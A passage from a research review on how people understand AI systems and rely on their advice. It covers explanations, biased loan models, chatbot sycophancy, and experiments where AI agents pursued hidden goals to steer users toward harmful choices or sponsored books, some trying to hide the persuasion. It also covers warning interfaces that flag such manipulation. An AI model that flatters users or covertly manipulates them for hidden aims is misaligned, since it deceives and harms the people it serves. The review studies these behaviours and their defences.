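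The extra lesson may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who didn't. Kulesza and colleagues report this as significant (p = .011), but they compared the 22 of 30 with an even split. Comparing the two groups directly gives about p = .06.

Even a stronger result would be weak evidence about reliance on advice, because a playlist has no correct answer and a listener can tell at once that a song is a bad choice. What people learned about AuPair helped them control it, which is a different task from catching a recommendation that looks right but isn't.

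### Planted errors in a writing assistant

Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. The participants used a modified version of CoAuthor, a text editor that offers up to five ways to continue a text when the writer presses a key. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the suggestions, and the researchers had it include one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

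Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the editor. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the editor worked, to give them a structural mental model as well as a functional one. It explained that a language model writes likely continuations of the text and that the program filters these before displaying them. The team expected this group to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

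The longer video did teach people about the mechanism. In a short test, 79% of those who watched it knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others. But five of the 24 who watched it did not correctly answer whether the program used AI at all, while everyone in the other group did. The researchers suspect that the five misread the question, which had "not" in it.

People who had learned about the mechanism wrote letters with more errors per word, contrary to the team's prediction. The difference, measured with the grammar checker Grammarly, was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). The table compares the groups on other measures. Its p values are two-sided, so they allow for a difference in either direction.

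| Measure | Video on use | Video on use and mechanism | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | .41 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | .51 |
| Share of the letter that people typed themselves | 61% | 58% | .61 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
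| "CoAuthor was easy to use" (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | .04 |
| "The suggestions were error-free" (1–5) | 1.71 | 2.13 | .14 |

The groups also edited suggestions and gave instructions at similar rates, so knowing how the program worked didn't change how people controlled it. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences between the groups.

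Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video made the program seem more competent, and that people then trusted it too much. They rightly present this as only a possible interpretation, because their survey had no question about trust. People in both groups noticed the mistakes and firmly disagreed that the suggestions were error-free. They also avoided many of the faulty ones. If someone had picked suggestions blindly, about 40% of their picks would have been faulty, compared with 22.6% in the better-informed group.

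Other explanations fit about as well. The researchers mention that people who knew the mechanism may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling. The nine-minute lecture may also have tired them. Viewers who heard that the program filters its suggestions could easily have assumed it removed bad grammar, although the filter only removed duplicates and blocked content.

The difference is also uncertain. The team analysed the accepted suggestions only to explore why the letters had turned out worse, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. English was the native language of 67% of the group with the short video but only 42% of the other group. After the team adjusted for this, the groups no longer differed significantly in faulty suggestions per word (p = .073) or in the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty (p = .132). The team reports no such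 adjustment for the errors in the finished letters, where it might matter most because people had typed about 60% of the text themselves. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way, with 22% of accepted suggestions faulty after the short video and 11% after the long one. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but the reversal is a reason for caution about the main study, which had only 48 participants.

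So the experiment is fair evidence that learning the mechanism didn't help, and weak evidence that it did harm. Understanding the process was also unlikely to help in this experiment, because the mechanism explained in the video had nothing to do with the mistakes. The researchers had added the mistakes in a separate step, and participants needed only good English to spot them. A language model that writes likely continuations might also invent a plausible job that an applicant never had. People who know how the model works would have a reason to look for that kind of error, so an experiment that included such errors could turn out differently.

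### More information, more agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gave some participants information about how the AI had reached each answer. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications together, and was right about 75% of them. Some participants saw only this overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict from the photographs alone and another from the specifications alone. Half of each group also read a short explanation of every verdict they saw.

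| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The paper measures appropriate reliance as the share of decisions that were correct. That share rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. Per 100 decisions, users with the fullest display gave about seven more correct answers when the AI was right and two fewer when it was wrong.

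Fuller displays hardly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. People followed right advice 68% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time with the plainest display, compared with 77% and 65% with the fullest. Their scores improved almost entirely because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Someone who accepted all the AI's advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

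The same change in behaviour would do harm with a bad enough AI. If q is the AI's accuracy, then

correct decisions = q × (right advice followed) + (1 − q) × (wrong advice overridden)

If people behaved as they did in this experiment, the fullest display would lead to more correct decisions than the plainest only when the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. With an AI that was right 30% of the time, the fullest display would lower the share of correct decisions from 51% to 48%.

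Across both levels of explanation, showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant (p = .074). It made people significantly more likely to follow right advice, but also significantly less likely to override wrong advice. Explanations significantly raised the share of correct decisions (p = .025) without clearly making people less likely to override wrong advice.

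Showing people the separate verdicts changed their decisions only when the verdicts agreed with each other. In those cases, people who saw them followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8% without them, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. People seem to have treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

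When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference. The display did not indicate what a conflict meant, and participants never found out which of their decisions were correct, so they had no way to learn whether to treat it as a warning. In a system where conflicts do predict errors, people who get feedback on their decisions might learn to use them.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which simply making explanations longer made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

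### First impressions

How people interpret an explanation also depends on what they have already seen the AI do. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave 110 students a program that searched cooking videos, which they used to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The program recognised some things well, including carrots, and others poorly, including pineapples.

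The students all checked the same rules, but about half started with rules that exposed the program's strengths and the rest with rules that exposed its weaknesses. About half of each group saw explanations, which showed the parts of a video each answer was based on and the program's confidence in what it had detected there.

Students who saw the program's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they accepted its answers too readily. Yet they gave better estimates of its accuracy on the things it did well, where the other group underrated it. The group that scored better on understanding the program therefore relied on it less appropriately. This makes sense because people catch errors by knowing a program's weaknesses, and the two groups estimated its accuracy on those about equally well.

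Explanations did not remove the effect of order or reduce mistakes about the rules. At the end, the students predicted how the program would classify 12 images. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. They had also run fewer searches for each rule, so they may have felt less need to check.

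Nourani and colleagues took their measurements after a task of about 20 minutes, which is too short to show that a first impression is permanent. AuPair users who were not taught how it worked were no closer to an accurate model after five days. But in Beggiato and Krems's driving experiment, people given a wrong description of cruise control corrected their mental models over six weeks, perhaps because a car's failure to brake is harder to misinterpret than an odd song choice by AuPair.

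### When lower trust is the right response

Understanding how a system works can also show people that it deserves less trust than they give it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), using surveys with 818 people in total. Participants saw seven loan decisions by a model that used the applicant's sex, among other features. In a test, the model had approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Charts showed how much each feature had pushed a decision towards approval or rejection. The researchers asked questions with correct answers, such as which feature had mattered most.

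Among the 438 people who saw one of six existing kinds of chart, those who understood the model better trusted it less (r = −.28). Perceived bias seems to explain this link. Each extra point on the comprehension test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. An extra point of comprehension therefore went with 0.63 points less trust through perceived bias (0.27 × 2.35), on a scale where the six charts' averages ranged from 46 to 58. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

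Follow-up experiments support this account. When Kaufman and colleagues added explicit numbers to a chart that had been hard to read, people understood the model better (d = 0.68), saw more bias (d = 0.22) and trusted the model less (d = −0.26). The team also trained a second model to approve men and women at nearly equal rates, and did the same for older and younger people. With the same style of chart, people trusted this model more (d = 0.44), even though it was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%). Their lower trust in the first model therefore reflected a real difference between the models, not just a general dislike of AI.

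Trust also changed for worse reasons. A busier version of the chart made the bias less noticeable and raised trust in the unfair model (d = 0.20). People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it shouldn't give them one. How well people thought they understood the model correlated only modestly with how well they actually understood it (r = .33).

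People should trust a system less when they learn it is worse than they had believed, but only for the cases where it is worse. Suppose a model is wrong about 15 of 100 loan applicants, 12 of them women it refused because of their sex. A loan officer who decides without the model is wrong about 25.

| What the loan officer does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 85 |
| Discovers the bias and ignores the model altogether | 75 |
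| Discovers the bias and reverses only the 12 refusals it caused | 97 |

An officer who notices the model's bias and abandons it has good reason to be angry with it, but makes more mistakes than one who never noticed the bias. The officer who gets 97 decisions right has what Lee and See call specific trust, and needs charts that show when sex changed a decision. Kaufman and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and did not record whether people accepted recommendations, so the surveys can't show which of these officers the participants would have acted like.

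### Which explanations help people catch errors?

Explaining how an AI reached its answer does not by itself give users evidence about the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* makes this point about its used-car explanations, which described the AI's reasoning but added no facts about the car. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who could see how a model had calculated its prediction were less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model instead of the case.

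Some explanations give people something to check. Suppose an AI tells a buyer that the price of a car is reasonable. If it adds that it has weighed the photographs and specifications carefully, its advice sounds more convincing, but it could add the same sentence for any car. If it adds that the price is fair for a car that has been driven 40,000 km, the buyer can check the listing. A buyer who finds 140,000 km there has caught the error without needing to know anything else about how the AI works.

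The loan charts worked similarly, except that people checked a reason rather than a fact. Anyone who saw that being a woman had counted against an applicant could object without knowing anything about machine learning. General process knowledge can also help if people can use it to work out what to check. For example, a buyer who knows that the AI never sees a car's service history has a good reason to ask for it.

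This is an inference from several results, because none of the experiments above compared checkable and uncheckable explanations of the same AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that comes closest to this comparison. Explanations raised trust in right and wrong answers alike, while sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. Readers can use a source to test an answer, whereas a fluent explanation may only make the answer sound better.

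People can also benefit from information about how reliable an AI is, as opposed to how it works. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* lists earlier studies in which people got better at telling good advice from bad after seeing information about the AI's error boundary: how likely the advice was to be right in that case, how uncertain the AI was, or where it tended to be accurate.

An explanation that people can check doesn't help those who don't check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) therefore distinguishes between helping people understand a system and getting them to consider the evidence for themselves. One way to get people to consider the evidence is a "cognitive forcing" design, which makes them think about a recommendation before they can accept it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that such designs reduce overreliance but can increase underreliance, and that AI literacy lessons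 have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

Results from classrooms are mixed as well. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. In an earlier experiment that it cites, a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. These results are compatible because students can become more thoughtful about when to ask an AI for help and still believe it when it is wrong.

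## What do people believe chatbots are trying to do?

An AI that reads forms or judges loan applications has one job, which its users can easily see. A chatbot will plan a holiday, check a contract or comfort someone, so its users have more room to disagree about what it is trying to do. Most research on users' beliefs about chatbots covers how chatbots produce answers rather than what their goals are.

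### Search engine, database or word predictor?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses their data. Most (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but few knew what happens when someone asks one a question.

| What a chatbot does when it answers | Share of adults |
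|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with only 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. As with the music recommender AuPair, using a chatbot seems to teach people little about how it works. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that chatbots can make things up (49% compared with 52%, a gap well within the survey's margin of error).

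The survey counted word prediction as the correct answer, but that is debatable. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "next-token prediction" as one of the misconceptions. A chatbot produces its text piece by piece, but calling this guesswork leaves out the later training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people prefer. The database answer is also less wrong than it was, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

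In the interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), eight people described ChatGPT as a kind of super searcher, four as something like magic, and six, all with technical backgrounds, as a single trained model that generates the reply. The study is small and old, but there too the most common view was that the chatbot searches for answers.

People who share one of these pictures can still disagree about what the chatbot is for. Someone who imagines a database may think that the company filled it with the best available facts, or that the company put its advertisers' products at the top.

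### Who does the chatbot work for?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, came closer to answering this question. They asked 21 people in the US to use made-up personal details to start booking a hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel site Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their data went.

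| How people pictured the chatbot | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| It does most of the work and passes data to its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| It is a window through which people deal with the parent company | 4 | 0 |
| It and the parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| It is a go-between that deals directly with the booking service | 9 | 21 |

No participant included OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in the data flow. Five participants had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, compared with 20 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues link the two findings, suggesting that people had fewer concerns about ChatGPT because their picture of it was simpler and more familiar.

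The individual results fit this explanation poorly. Nine people drew both chatbots the same way, as go-betweens with no parent company, but eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Google's reputation may explain part of the gap, and some participants noted that ChatGPT hadn't asked them for sensitive information.

These people were drawing a hotel booking, and the Expedia logo was on the screen, so it would also be wrong to conclude that they had never heard of OpenAI or thought it had no interests.

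Commercial aims came up when the conversation turned to privacy. Nine of the 21 interviewees worried about companies using their data without consent, six worried about surveillance, and four suspected that their information would be sold to marketers. One of them quoted "If you're not paying, you're the product." Because the interviewers had asked about data, these counts probably overstate how often such aims come to mind in ordinary use. The worries also concern what happens to data after a conversation, and someone who expects Google to sell their data can still assume that the chatbot's list of hotels is impartial.

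People think more about a chatbot's answers when it behaves oddly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users explain sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. Some blamed the training data, since ChatGPT learned from human writing. Others argued that OpenAI made it agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. A third group held users responsible, because they shape the chatbot by how they talk to it. These explanations show that some users think about the developer's aims, but they don't show how many do, and people who have noticed the flattery are probably more suspicious than most.

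People seem less familiar with the idea that chatbots are trained on human approval. The closest belief in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* was that the system treats what users type as a sign of quality. Someone who believes this can partly explain why chatbots flatter users, since a system that learns from approval can learn to seek it.

Other users attribute goals to the chatbot itself. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants speculated about technical design but also attributed intentions and social motives to the model. These explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Experience may affect whether users attribute intentions to a chatbot. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research in which people who knew computer science and heavy users of language models treated a nonsensical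 answer as an error, while novices thought the model had decided to give it.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how common such beliefs are. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* reports that 40% of American users think the models will probably develop their own identity and goals, but this is a prediction and doesn't specify which goals. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of US adults in a Pew survey did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly, which also doesn't show what goals they think chatbots have.

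### Machines, tools and companions

Public messages about AI also differ in what they imply about its intentions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested the effect of three such messages on people without special knowledge of AI. Each was a video of under five minutes, based on one of Dennett's stances:

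- The machine video (physical stance) explained the mechanism that generates text.
- The tool video (design stance) explained which tasks language models are good for.
- The companion video (intentional stance) presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

A fourth group watched nothing. All 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three categories, which the team called cognitive (such as remembering things), physiological (such as feeling tired) and emotional. "Having intentions" fell into the emotional category, along with free will and self-awareness.

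| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings, while the machine and tool videos did not clearly change people's beliefs about mental capacities. Even after the companion video, the emotional average stayed near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers still doubted that language models have such capacities. The average covers many capacities besides intentions, so belief in intentions may have changed more or less than the average did.

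The overall effect remained when the team excluded the five capacities that the video mentioned, so people were drawing conclusions beyond what the video told them. Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings, although the videos supported quite different views of what a language model is.

Nine months later, Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult two-option factual questions after reading a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half contained contradictions, such as a statement that people can dive at a sunken city followed by one that the authorities have banned diving there.

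The companion video again raised belief in mental capacities but did not change overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, and the differences were not significant.

The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Among those who watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

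This result is promising, but it doesn't show that people relied on Theta more appropriately. The researchers had made Theta's inconsistent answers right as often as its consistent ones, so rejecting more of them would not, on average, lead to more correct decisions. Outside the experiment, contradictory answers probably are more likely to be wrong, so the same wariness could be useful. The machine video also taught people how the model works, so its effect can't be attributed to a change in what they thought the model was trying to do.

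### Attributed minds and advice-taking

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) looked for a link between such beliefs and reliance without trying to change the beliefs. In the summer of 2024, 410 people in the US rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. The ratings formed two groups, intelligence (including planning, reasoning and memory), which averaged 59, and experience (including happiness, fear and guilt), which averaged 12.

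In each of 40 rounds, the same people decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. About half did this task before the ratings and half after.

People changed their first answer 58% of the time when the advice contradicted it. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often (p < .001), while those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often (p = .042). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may take intelligence as a sign of accuracy and see an emotional AI as volatile or biased.

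Beliefs about whether ChatGPT is conscious were also related differently to trust and reliance. People who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = .25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −.10).

These correlations don't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people accept its answers. People who have always found it useful might do both. The results may differ for personal advice, where a capacity for emotion could seem more relevant than a good memory.

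The experiment also can't be used to judge appropriate reliance, because the advice came from people who had done the quiz earlier, not from ChatGPT. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%), so someone who attributed great intelligence to the adviser and always followed it would have gained nothing. Participants' final answers were right 63.1% of the time.

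Together, the study and the video experiment suggest one reason why the companion message did not change reliance. The video raised belief in both cognitive and emotional capacities. If belief in cognitive capacities makes people follow advice more and belief in emotional capacities makes them follow it less, the two effects could cancel out. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Neither experiment asked what people thought the model was trying to achieve.

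### What would the right answer be?

An answer key for beliefs about a chatbot's goals could come from at least four places, which roughly match the four senses of "goal".

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave. Both are public, so anyone can check a user's beliefs about a chatbot's goals against them. But they describe the behaviour a company is aiming for, which may differ from the behaviour it gets, and a company can want both honest answers and more subscribers. A user who believes that ChatGPT exists to win subscribers could therefore be right even if the Model Spec never mentions subscribers. Few users are likely to have read these documents, given that *From Awareness to Practice*, a survey of chatbot users in the US, found low awareness even of privacy policies.

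A business that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model written instructions that users never see. In Yun, Taranova and Wang's *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot called Day, not knowing at first that it had a goal for each conversation. If the business shares its instructions, researchers can use them to check precisely whether users are right about the chatbot's goals, but the correct answers can be opposite for two chatbots that run on the same model.

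Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, train a second program (a reward model) to predict which ones people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) treats the reward model as the source of a chatbot's choices and distinguishes this from having intentions, which involve a commitment to a course of action. On that view, a user who denies that a chatbot has intentions can still be right about its objective. But few users could be expected to say that a chatbot is trying to score well with a reward model, and that answer doesn't settle what the chatbot learned from the scores. It may have learned to be helpful, to sound confident, or to agree with people.

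As with the recipe assistant, researchers can check users' predictions against what the chatbot does. Suppose a travel company's chatbot gives holiday advice, and a user asks about a plan to see Rome, Paris and Athens in three days. The researchers submit this bad plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's.

| Supposed goal | Response to the user's own plan | Response to the stranger's plan |
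|---|---|---|
| Give honest advice | Criticises it | Criticises it |
| Please the user | Praises it | Criticises it |
| Sell the company's tours | Recommends a tour instead | Recommends a tour instead |

Suppose the chatbot praises the user's own plan in 80 of 100 trials and the stranger's plan in 25 of 100. A user who said the chatbot tries to please people predicted this behavior better than one who said it gives honest advice or sells tours.

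The result still doesn't explain why the chatbot flatters people. The flattery may come from polite human writing in its training data, from training on ratings that favored praise, or from an instruction to be encouraging. Researchers with access to the underlying model could remove the company's instructions and repeat the trials. If the flattery continued, the instructions would not be needed to explain it. Separating the effects of the writing and the ratings is much harder, because it would require training versions of the model without one or the other, which even the developer may not have done.

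Researchers therefore can't grade all the users who disagreed about ChatGPT's flattery in the same way. Anyone can test the prediction that ChatGPT will flatter a user, but the claim that OpenAI wanted it to is about what people at the company decided, and checking that would take the company's internal records. A fair test would score the prediction and the explanation separately, and leave the explanation unscored where nobody has established the answer.

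## Does knowing an AI's goals change how far people rely on it?

Most users have only a vague idea of whom a chatbot works for. To find out whether this matters, researchers give an AI agent a secret aim and let people ask it for advice. In some experiments, they also tell people about the aim to see what difference knowing it makes.

### Advice from an agent with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Each person considered three imaginary decisions, either financial (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or emotional (such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend). Each decision had one option that best suited the situation and three that were harmful in some way. For example, one product was cheap at first but needed a subscription that would exceed the buyer's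 budget. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of persuasion strategies from psychology. Participants learned about the goals only at the end.

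| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
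| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial switches (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the second agent), but the gap is large in both sets of figures. People who had talked to an agent with a hidden goal also rated the option it was pushing 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower.

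Sabour and colleagues didn't ask people whether they suspected an ulterior motive. The last two rows include only those who brought it up themselves, so they probably understate suspicion. In the financial decisions, about 11 of the roughly 39 people using the agent with the extra strategies voiced suspicion, compared with about 5 of the roughly 39 using the other agent with a hidden goal. Yet the two groups made about the same number of harmful switches, which hints that suspicion gave little protection. These numbers are small, though, and the suspicious people may have been the ones who resisted.

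No group in this trial knew the agent's goal, so it can't show what that knowledge would have done.

### Exposing the goal during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that alerts people to an AI agent's hidden goal during the conversation. They had 488 people in the US ask an agent for advice on a topic of their choice. The agent secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

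After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a reply to see an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

Before and after the conversation, people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how true a statement was. The agent was trying to raise this rating, so a positive change means it succeeded. People rated their confidence in that answer on a second slider, also from 0 to 100. The last three ratings in the table are on seven-point scales, and the last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

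| | Ordinary chat | Chat with disclosures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | +15.3 | +3.3 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence in that belief | +11.2 | +10.7 | 0.02 |
| Trust that the agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Advice seemed biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

The disclosures reduced the change in people's beliefs by 78%. They lowered people's opinion of the agent's intentions more than they reduced how much people planned to follow its advice, which is consistent with the weak link between trust and reliance in other research.

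The shift in belief may have been smaller partly because people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read several warnings about manipulation may not want to admit they changed their mind. The interface also revealed tactics and incentives together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from knowing the goal.

The group with the ordinary chat window offers a somewhat cleaner test, though only at the end of the study, when the researchers told everyone that the agent had instructions to manipulate them and what its hidden incentive was. This group's average intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, less than the 1.01 gap between the groups before the disclosure. Smith and colleagues didn't ask for the belief rating again, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift lasted after the disclosure.

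Even with the disclosures on screen, people confronted the agent about its intentions in fewer than 5% of their messages, while they argued with the content of its advice in 28%. The more often people argued with the content, the less they shifted towards the agent's aim, but the link was weak (r = −.13) and may only reflect that people who were already hard to persuade argued more. Confronting the agent about its intentions was not reliably linked to the direction of the shift (r = −.08).

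The interface took its information from the agent's own plan for each reply, a plan that no real product would have access to. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics and incentives from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. A version that worked from the text would miss some manipulation and flag some honest advice as manipulative.

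False alarms could matter, because distrust spread beyond this one agent. Among people who had seen the disclosures, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18. In the other group, agreement barely changed (4.60 to 4.54), even though by then they had also learned about the hidden goal.

### "Sponsored" labels and warnings

Commercial chatbots are more likely to carry a short label than a running commentary. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such a label on 2,012 regular ebook readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants reported whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named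 that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

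People who saw the warning and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even with a 12-point drop, nearly half of people would still choose a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a normal randomised one, because the group with labels took part in a separate study about two weeks after the group without them.

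Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without recognising the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Their analysis of the chats suggests this is partly because a label on a sponsored book doesn't alert people to how the chatbot describes the other books. It often described those briefly or with added caveats, and what it wrote about them was the factor most strongly linked to whether people chose a sponsored book.

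After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and that the study was about persuasion. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen labels from the start, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

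The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these were as good as the rest. A reader who knew about the sponsorship could reasonably have followed the advice and stuck with a sponsored book if they liked the sound of it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about a chatbot's tendency rather than its goal. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Participants saw one of three banners or none. The first banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, the second added that this can harm relationships and well-being, and the third stated only that the chatbot was an AI.

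The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right, or on whether they intended to apologise or make amends. The banner about AI had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to some of the significant effects on trust. The margins of error include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the team had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the result for this belief is inconclusive by that standard. There is stronger evidence that the warnings had no useful effect on making amends, at least for the longer warning.

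Few studies have systematically examined the effects of disclosing advertisements in chatbots, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answers.

### When human advisers admit a conflict of interest

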